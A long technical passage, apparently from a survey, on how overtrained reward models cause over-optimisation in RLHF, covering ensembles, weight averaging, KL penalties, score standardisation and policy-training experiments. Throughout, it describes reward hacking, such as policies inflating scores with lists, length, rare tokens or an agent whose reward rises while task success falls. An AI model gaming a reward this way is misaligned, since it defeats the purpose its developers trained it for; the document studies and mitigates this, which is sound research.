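*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a different sense. It defines an answer's calibrated reward as the share of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that the answer outscores, with ties counting as half. To estimate this, a developer samples answers from the starting policy and scores them all. An answer that outscores 80 of 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of 0.8.

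This method needs no new labels and depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them has no effect. A team that uses it can choose a reward-model checkpoint by how well it ranks answers and ignore how wide its margins have grown. Balashankar and colleagues prove that training a policy on the resulting reward gives the best trade-off between the KL penalty and the win rate, measured with the reward model, against the starting policy. They also report that the method reduces reward hacking, in which a policy gains score through features that the reward model wrongly rewards.

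But the ranks don't measure whether the reward model is right. If it wrongly ranks an answer first, that answer gets a calibrated reward close to 1, just as the best answer would.

Ranks can also exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose a policy names each of the seven colours of the rainbow equally often, and the colours' scores differ only in the third decimal place. The calibrated rewards would run from 0.07 for the lowest-scoring colour to 0.93 for the highest, and the policy would learn to favour some colours over others, although all are equally correct.

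## Stopping on disagreement among several reward models

Measuring calibration requires labels, which are scarcest for the new answers that a policy writes during training. A developer can measure disagreement on these answers without labeling them, by training several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores for each answer. If the scores differ widely, at least some of the models must be wrong, but models that agree may all be wrong in the same way.

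### Building an ensemble

The simplest way to get different reward models is to change the random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of one language model on identical data. Each copy had its own seed, which changed its initial scoring layer and the order of its training pairs.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data. For each member, they randomly counted each pair either twice or not at all, with equal probability, and kept that choice for later epochs, so each member learned from about half the pairs. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data, because training on less raised held-out loss and worsened the results.

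In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the language models on which they built their reward models. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version with five seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. Few teams could afford to repeat the pretraining.

Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of one network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten scoring layers, each with only 2,048 weights, on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Members can also have separate LoRA matrices, which protect better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers do, according to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025).

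### Putting the scores on one scale

Only the differences between a reward model's scores affect its predictions, so two models can make the same predictions for a prompt even if one scores every answer ten points higher. Comparing their raw scores would wrongly suggest that they disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss for each pair:

0.01 × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

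The term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so all members' scores centre on roughly the same value. A developer could also take each member's average score over a fixed set of answers to the prompt and subtract it from that member's scores.

The usual measure of disagreement among reward models is the variance of their scores for the same answer. This is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

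| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| Odd answer | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.17 |

The odd answer has the higher mean, but only because of model 1. Coste and colleagues tested two scoring rules that guard against this. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score from any member, which is 1.9 for the ordinary answer and 1.0 for the odd one. Variance-penalised scoring uses

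mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, the ordinary answer scores 2.0 and the odd one 0.9. Both rules prefer the ordinary answer, while the plain mean prefers the odd one.

If model 3 added ten points to both answers, the variance would rise to 22.9 for the ordinary answer and 18.7 for the odd one. The variance penalty would then favour the odd answer, even though no model's ranking of the two answers would have changed.

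The effect of λ also depends on the spread of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same λ penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. As margins widen with longer training, a λ that suited an early set of checkpoints may be too severe for a later one.

### How disagreement could guide stopping

The reward models should agree about kinds of answer that appear often in the training pairs, because they all learn from the same evidence. On rarer kinds, each model can fit different noise, and their scores diverge. A developer could have the models score a fixed set of unlabelled answers after every few hundred updates and stop training when their disagreement starts to rise.

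The three-armed bandit, in which C has a single lucky win over A, shows how this might work. Suppose each member trains on a random half of the comparisons, as in Gleave and Irving's method. All members will learn nearly the same margin between A and B, typically within about 0.1 of the right value. But after 7,400 steps, members whose half includes C's win will give C about a 95% chance of beating A, while the others will give C 38%. This gap keeps growing with further training.

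With five members, there is a 6% chance that all keep the comparison or all drop it, and so agree about C. If the members differ only in their seeds, they will always agree, because they all train on C's win. Seeds matter more in a real network, where members can use different features to memorise the same label.

The developer would also have to separate real disagreement from wider score margins, which raise the variance without changing the rankings. The share of answer pairs that the reward models rank differently is a safer signal because it doesn't depend on the offset or spread of their scores.

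Some evidence for the general idea comes from ordinary classifiers. Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), in *United We Stand*, analysed a regression model and predicted that the variance among separately trained models would rise when overfitting began. They then found this pattern in commonly used deep networks.

A literature search found no published recipe that stops reward-model training based on disagreement among several models. Teams that train ensembles use other stopping rules. Coste and colleagues trained every member for five epochs, and Eisenstein and colleagues picked each member's best checkpoint on a validation set. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained with a single scoring layer until the loss reached 0.3, added the other nine, and then measured disagreement. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained four-member ensembles for simulated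 control tasks, using early stopping with a patience of five epochs.

One likely reason is that a developer would have to train several models to decide when to stop training one. Most teams that train an ensemble use its disagreement later, while optimising the policy, to lower the scores of disputed answers.

### Penalising disagreement during policy optimisation

Coste and colleagues tested this in a version of the gold reward model set-up. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, an open project for simulating human feedback. The model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

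The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They were trained for five epochs, or about 1,800 updates, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and reached between 60% and 75% accuracy on validation data. The team then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against single reward models and against ensembles of five, using best-of-n (with n up to 12,500) and PPO (for 3,000 steps).

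Compared with the average single model, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score under best-of-n sampling by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither worst-case nor variance-penalised scoring led to over-optimisation. Scoring by the plain mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one member's inflated score can still raise the average.

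A percentage gain in score depends on where zero falls on the scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, answers chosen by the ensemble beat those chosen by a single model about 58% of the time, according to the gold model. The table shows the corresponding win rates for the smallest and largest reward models, also with noisy labels.

| Reward-model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
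|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging produced most of the gain in best-of-n, and penalising disagreement added only a few points. In PPO the penalty mattered more, adding seven or eight points to the win rate. The PPO figures vary by about three points depending on which single model is used for comparison, so the exact gains are uncertain.

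With no KL penalty, both cautious scoring rules reduced over-optimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented over-optimisation without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required β = 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

The team also tracked the variance among the members' scores during PPO with noisy labels. It grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean score, but rose by only about 20% with a variance penalty. So the policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that the members disagreed about, as one would expect if it was exploiting individual members' errors.

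Coste and colleagues also compared the held-out loss of five 44-million-parameter reward models trained on clean labels. The model with the highest loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while some with lower loss did. The five losses differed only slightly, so the result mainly shows that small differences in held-out loss are a poor reason to choose one seed over another.

The study shows that an ensemble can help when its members have trained for far longer than the usual single epoch. It did not vary the number of epochs, so it does not show whether stopping earlier would have helped as much.

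### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. On each of these tasks, the 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on validation data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Disagreement between models revealed differences that accuracy did not. Two 3-billion-parameter models with separate pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models that shared pretraining.

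The more varied ensembles also gave better results. In best-of-64 on the summaries, the chosen answer beat the starting policy's answer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean score of five that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean score of five pretrained separately. For the separately pretrained ensemble, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5% and taking the lowest score gave 88.3%, so averaging worked at least as well as penalising disagreement. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

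Policy training optimized more strongly against the ensembles. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for assistant policies trained with PPO on 220-million-parameter reward models, at three values of the KL coefficient β.

| β | One reward model | Mean of five, shared pretraining | Mean of five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
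| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Even the best ensemble's score fell when β dropped from 0.05 to 0.025, though much less than the single model's. Over-optimisation was rarer with larger reward models, but evaluation by a separate AI judge that had not seen the preference data showed more of it than evaluation by the larger reward model.

All members of the ensemble shared some errors. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data. After training against the ensemble, or against any of three of the five individual reward models, the policy used lists in roughly half its answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. When the team instead trained a policy to write summaries that were factually consistent with an article, every member rewarded short summaries with few numbers, which have fewer details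 to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to reveal uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the members may extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. The variance of their scores then stays low, so a rule that penalises or stops on disagreement has no effect.

Coste and colleagues probably got more encouraging results largely because their label errors were random. The labels they reversed favoured no particular kind of answer, whereas human annotators who like long answers bias every reward model in the ensemble towards length.

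Splitting the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to complete household tasks in a text-based game. The reward model scored each action by how likely it was to lead to success. The agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, eventually dropping from 82% to 70%, while its reward kept rising. Choudhury then trained several reward models on separate parts of the data to see whether they would detect the problem, but the reward from all of them rose during training.

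The paper covers this test in one sentence and doesn't give the number of models or the variance between their scores. The scores could have spread apart while they all rose. Still, a developer who waited for one model's score to fall would not have stopped training the agent in time.

### Checkpoints from one run

Saved checkpoints can substitute for an ensemble with little extra compute, because they come from a training run the developer has already done. In the bandit, comparing checkpoints would even reveal an error that would not show up as disagreement between ensemble members with different seeds, because C's score keeps rising from one checkpoint to the next after the margin between A and B has settled.

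But the scores of two nearly identical programs may change either because the model is memorising noise or because the later checkpoint has learned which program works, and distinguishing the two cases requires labels.

Developers can also combine checkpoints instead of choosing one. Stern and colleagues did this for classifiers by choosing the class that models agreed on most consistently across training epochs. This removed the harm from overfitting and often beat early stopping.

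The evidence for reward models is weaker. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies GAN-RM, an image reward model that learns to tell a small set of good examples from a generator's ordinary output. The paper compares three ways to select images with GAN-RM: using one checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, averaging several checkpoints, or letting several vote.

| Method | ImageReward (higher is better) | PickScore (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
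|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.048 | 19.612 | 14.48 |
| Average | 0.067 | 19.624 | 14.56 |
| Vote | 0.063 | 19.618 | 14.61 |

ImageReward and PickScore estimate human preference, while FID measures how closely the selected images resemble a target set. Averaging and voting did slightly better on ImageReward and PickScore and slightly worse on FID. The paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so differences this small could be due to chance.

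### Averaging the weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models to make a single one. This works only if the models started from the same pretrained network, which keeps their weights close enough for the average to be a usable model. Scoring an answer with the averaged model takes no more compute than with one reward model, whereas an ensemble of six takes six times as much.

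The team first tried averaging two checkpoints from one run, saved after 8,000 and 10,000 steps, but this was less accurate on unfamiliar summaries than averaging separate runs. Early checkpoints are less accurate, and late ones are too similar for averaging to help much. The final method therefore averages the last checkpoints of separate runs, which differ in data order, learning rate, dropout and sometimes the stage of earlier fine-tuning they started from.

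Averaging weights can also reduce memorisation. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the runs' scores gives that feature a strength proportional to p, but averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because the averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. If 90% of runs learn a general feature and 10% learn a quirk, the general feature is nine times as strong as the quirk after averaging scores and 81 times as strong after averaging weights.

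The experiments fitted this account. The team reversed 25% of the training labels and compared the two kinds of average for a pair of reward models. The weight average reproduced fewer of the reversed labels and was more accurate on summaries from new sources. Averaging weights may therefore undo some of the harm from training too long on noisy labels, but the study did not test this by varying the length of training.

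A policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the AI that had also labelled the training data. Averaging ten models delayed over-optimisation further but did not raise the policy's peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

A weight average produces only one score per answer, so a developer who wants to measure disagreement has to keep the separate models as well. Averaging also preserves what the runs have in common. Ramé and colleagues warn that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the average probably will too.

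## How a reward model's errors reach the policy

Overtraining can stretch all of a reward model's scores by the same factor, and it can also make a few scores far too high or too low. A developer can cancel the uniform stretch by changing one setting. The misplaced scores are harder to correct because they steer the policy towards wrong answers.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The exact solution given earlier for training with a KL penalty follows from the quantity that the policy should maximise for each prompt:

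Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the starting policy towards high-reward answers. The odds between any two answers are then

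π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The formula divides every margin by β, so multiplying all the scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If a reward model's margins grow fourfold and the team does not change β, the policy trains with a quarter of the intended penalty.

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 1. A margin of 1 in favour of A gives odds of 2.7 to 1, so the policy writes A 73% of the time. A margin of 4 gives odds of 55 to 1, or 98%. If A is better, the wider margin does no harm. But if the reward model has ranked the pair wrongly, the policy writes the worse answer 98% of the time instead of 73%.

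The stretch also increases the effect of rare errors on the policy. In the earlier example, an odd answer was scored five points too high, and policy training with β at 2 raised its share from 0.1% to about 1%. If overtraining stretched all the scores fourfold and β stayed at 2, the share would reach about 96%.

The best β therefore depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, but it dropped less with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's explanation is that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. A difference in the spread of the two models' scores could also have shifted the best β.

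The equivalence holds for the ideal final policy, which real training may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of weakening the KL penalty over time. One periodically replaced the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. Each round ideally multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β) again, so i rounds should produce the same policy as a single round with β/i. The other method kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i directly. It did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets, even though both methods have the same ideal policy at every stage.

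Without a KL penalty, the scale of the scores hardly matters, because the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if its score is only slightly higher. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs. They rescaled their reward models' scores only after training the policies, and expected this to make little difference to PPO because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of the gradients.

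### What standardising the scores removes

Many teams standardise the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying every score by four doesn't change the standardised scores, because it also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by four. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and so do scores of 4, 8, 12 and 24. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, calculated the mean and standard deviation once for each reward model, from ten answers to each of 500 prompts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an alternative to PPO, normally standardises the scores separately for each prompt, over a group of answers that the policy has just generated.

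Standardising scores over a whole dataset doesn't remove differences in spread between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have two very different answers with scores of 2 and −2, and the other half have two similar answers with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. After standardisation, the gaps between the two scores are 2.7 and 0.7. With β at 1, the policy will favour the higher-scoring answer by about 16 to 1 on the first kind of prompt and only 2 to 1 on the second.

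GRPO removes this difference by rescaling each prompt's scores to the same spread, but this can magnify trivial gaps between them. Scores of 2.001, 2.002, 2.003 and 2.006 become the same four numbers as before, so the policy learns as much from differences in the third decimal place as from large ones.

Neither method can correct a wrong ranking. If seven answers in a group of eight score 0 and the eighth wrongly scores 5, standardisation turns the 5 into 2.6 and each 0 into −0.4. A wrong score of 50 would also become 2.6. Standardising within a group therefore limits how strongly one inflated score can push the policy, but the push is still in the wrong direction.

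### How best-of-n and policy training find errors

The three-armed bandit of Zhu and colleagues lets us compare the methods on one overtrained reward model. The true scores are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so a policy's average true score equals the share of its answers that are A. C is the answer with the lucky win. The table gives the share of A after optimisation, calculated from the reward model's predictions at three points in its training. It assumes that the starting policy writes each answer a third of the time, and both policy columns use the exact solution with β = 1.

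| Reward-model training steps | Best-of-4 | Policy, raw scores | Policy, standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 72% |
| 7,400 | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| 69,000 | 19% | 1% | 12% |

Best-of-n gets worse only once, when C's score overtakes A's after about 600 steps. After that it picks C whenever C is in the sample, however large C's lead. The policy trained on raw scores keeps getting worse as the lead grows. Standardising the scores slows the decline, but the policy still ends up far below the 33% it started with. As β approaches zero, a policy trained on either set of scores would write only C.

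Best-of-n can also move only a limited distance from the starting policy. It can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under that policy, because an answer has to appear in the sample to be chosen. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Policy training has no such limit. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

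Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, don't find every error quickly, though. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the push that an answer receives is

π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

Training barely raises the probability of an answer that the policy almost never writes, however high its score. If an answer starts at a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it takes about ten times as long to become common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves a related result for a broader class of policies. If a reward model is wrong only about sufficiently improbable answers, training on it for a limited time gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward. The threshold for "sufficiently improbable" falls exponentially as training gets longer. So in the odd-answer example, training would eventually lead to the 96% share, but a short run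 might stop well before then.

Answers share features, so an update that makes a language model more likely to give one answer also changes the probability of others. If slightly longer answers score well, an update makes all long answers more likely, including some longer than any the policy has yet written. The next batch contains those answers, and the process repeats. The policy can eventually produce answers that it would almost never have written at the start and that were not in the reward model's training data. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score.

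A memorised error in the reward model is more likely to cause trouble if it inflates the scores of a whole format than if it inflates the score of one exact phrase. In a short run, the policy will probably not find the phrase, but it can find the format much more easily because it already writes some answers that come close to it.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

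best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The paper's constants α and β are renamed a and b here to avoid confusing β with the KL coefficient, which is unrelated. Each method has its own values of a and b.

In best-of-n, a is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and b determines how soon the gain shrinks. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For PPO, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The PPO formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

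Gao and colleagues link each constant to a different kind of error. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, partly because optimization selects answers whose scores are inflated by random noise. The constant a is therefore smaller than the slope of the proxy score. If the noise is independent of quality and well behaved, it slows the gold score's rise but can't cause the later fall. They attribute most of that fall to answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's scores become unreliable. Larger reward models had smaller values of b under both methods, while a barely changed for PPO.

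The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the logarithm in the PPO formula is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted that formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

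PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain, but it also moved further before quality fell, so the curves don't show that best-of-n is safer at a given KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked slightly higher.

In their runs, raising the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the curve but did not change the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the same holds elsewhere, a reward model whose scores are uniformly stretched lets the policy move further along the same curve. Misplaced scores are worse because they should change the curve, probably by raising b.

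More preference data can raise the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true quality can't exceed

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. The limit applies however a team fits its reward model, so extra epochs can't raise it, whereas new comparisons can. The returns are small, however. If the gain grows as √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

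The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer. Real reward models do generalise, and a second epoch might help them do so. Still, the predicted shape fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-n, although log M explained 99.0%.

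Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with the exact KL-penalised solution, applied to 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting policy. That method only reweights existing answers and leaves out the gradual movement towards new ones, so it may understate the errors that PPO can find.

### The risk of stopping too early

An undertrained reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer. With β at 1, a score difference of 0.1 between two equally likely answers shifts their odds to only 1.1 to 1, so the policy barely changes.

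Razin and colleagues study this problem through reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the time t that policy training needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is calculated for the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The limit applies to both the true reward and the score used in training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the limit tenfold.

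When all the likely answers score close to the average, r(y) minus the average is near zero for each of them, so the gradient is tiny. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. It assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that training takes infinitely small steps, and that the gradients are exact. Real methods estimate gradients from a few samples, which usually makes a small gradient even harder to follow.

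A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be a poor one for training a policy. For a simplified policy with a separate number for each answer, Razin and colleagues prove that progress can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with one that gets almost every ranking wrong, because it scores a single good answer far above all the others. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible choice.

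To test the theory, the team trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They built a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but removed most of the variance. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones. In the first two epochs of policy training, one of the learned reward models improved the policy more than ArmoRM did, though true quality later levelled off sooner and could fall.

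The team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy in three variations. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the policy's improvement after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
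| 1 billion, different supervised training | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Variance was a much better predictor of how quickly the training reward rose than of true improvement. With only six reward models in each experiment, a correlation below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance, so the link between variance and true improvement is clear only in the first row. An average of variance and accuracy predicted true improvement better in all four experiments, with correlations of 0.94, 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73.

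High variance can also speed up reward hacking. In a second set of experiments, the team used four published reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train policies with roughly 1 to 3 billion. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on the policies' own answers and had the highest variance for every policy. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, it raised the training reward by 0.87 but the true reward by only 0.24. A more accurate reward model with lower variance raised the training reward by only 0.42 but the true reward by slightly more, 0.27.

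The sixth reward model's handicap also depends partly on the training method. GRPO's usual standardisation would remove it, because dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.001. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the published reward models.

### Useful variance or a larger scale

Longer training widens a reward model's margins, so it usually raises the raw variance of the scores. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c² but adds no information about which answers are better. Razin and colleagues point out that this scaling also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients, and in preliminary experiments it did not change their results.

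They standardised the scores over all prompts for their main comparisons, which excludes this kind of variance by giving every reward model a total variance of 1. A reported reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the variation was between answers to the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts. Stretching all the scores doesn't change that share. Only the variation between answers to the same prompt can guide the policy, because adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt doesn't change which one the policy should prefer.

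Longer training could raise that share by teaching the reward model subtle differences between answers, such as which of two similar programs works, or by making it memorise noise. In the bandit, the variance of the reward model's scores over three equally likely answers is 0.17 after ten steps, close to the 0.22 of the true scores. After 69,000 steps it is 5.9, and nearly all of the increase comes from C's lucky win. A policy trained on that reward model would quickly learn to write C.

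Razin and colleagues trained each of their own reward models for one epoch, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger. A developer could find out by scoring the same ten answers to each of several hundred prompts with every checkpoint, and collecting labels for some pairs of answers. If the share of score variance that lies within prompts rises along with accuracy on those pairs, the extra training is probably useful. If the share stays the same while the raw scores spread out, the developer can raise β to compensate. If the share rises but accuracy stays flat or falls, the developer has a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

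## Experiments that varied reward-model training and measured the policy

Few teams have trained policies on reward models that differ mainly in how long they were trained, and their results support different conclusions. In one experiment, the policy over-optimised even though its reward model was the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. In another, two extra epochs of training made a reward model clearly worse at ranking answers but hardly changed the policy trained on it.

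### A reward model stopped at its lowest loss

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a reward model saved before it began to overfit would be safe to optimise, as it should be if overfitting caused most over-optimisation. They used the reward models described earlier, which began to overfit after one to two epochs. They measured held-out loss every 100 updates, kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss, and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it.

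The gold reward model was trained on the same dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It relabelled the training pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, which suggests that the team drew each label at random with the predicted probability. If so, a pair whose scores differed by one point would get the less likely label 27% of the time, and the labels would contain the kind of disagreement that the gold labels of Gao and colleagues lacked.

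The policy still over-optimised within a few thousand training steps, as measured by the gold score. When the team instead trained the reward model with iterative data smoothing, which gradually softens the labels, the gold score kept rising. On comparisons of summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed clearly in gold score. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the scores as numbers.

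The policy was only weakly constrained. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, so in the exact solution given earlier, a reward 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^100. The paper also lists a clip range of 2, where 0.2 is usual. PPO uses the clip range to limit how much a round of updates can change the policy, so unless the figure is a misprint, each round could change the policy unusually far.

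Stopping at the lowest loss was therefore not enough to prevent the policy's decline under strong optimisation. It may still have helped, since a policy trained on a later checkpoint of the same reward model might have declined sooner or further. The team did not run that comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also measured policies in their bandit simulation, calculating the ideal policy at many strengths of KL penalty. Ordinary training led to over-optimisation, and so did a pessimistic version that deducted points from answers with few comparisons. The team suggests that the deduction failed because the scores had no upper limit, so a finite deduction couldn't cancel a score advantage that kept growing. Smoothing led the policy to the best answer, though the simulation was run only once.

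### Policies trained on successive checkpoints

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared policies trained on reward models from many points in training. They used a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training questions. A separate reward model, built on a text encoder called Longformer, scored each of three qualities: factuality, relevance and completeness. The policies were three sizes of Google's T5, with roughly 60 million to 770 million parameters, trained with PPO. Another reward model for each quality then scored the trained policies' answers.

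| Quality | Reward-model training steps | Reward-model accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones, and the pattern was similar at all three policy sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, but they measured accuracy on test data, so the most accurate reward model had not overfitted by that measure. It might have overfitted as measured by loss, which the main results don't include.

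Chance could also produce much of this pattern. If ten reward models lead to equally good policies and the measured differences are noise, the most accurate reward model has a 10% chance of producing the highest-scoring policy. Over nine comparisons, one for each combination of quality and policy size, the probability that it never does so is 0.9⁹, or 39%. A fairer test would compare the average policy from the moderately accurate group with the average from the most accurate group.

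The judges are another reason to doubt the result, because they get between 22% and 30% of their own test cases wrong and each is only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model under test. Models this similar probably share some errors, which should make the judges favour policies trained on the most accurate reward models. The result goes against that bias, which makes it slightly more credible. But a policy can also score well with an inaccurate judge without writing better answers.

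The team stopped a run whenever the policy exceeded a set KL divergence from its starting point. Later reward-model checkpoints tend to have more widely spread scores, which can push a policy to that limit sooner, so some policies trained on them may have received less training. The KL measurements are inconclusive, since the best reward model led to a lower average divergence than the most accurate one for relevance but a higher one for factuality and completeness.

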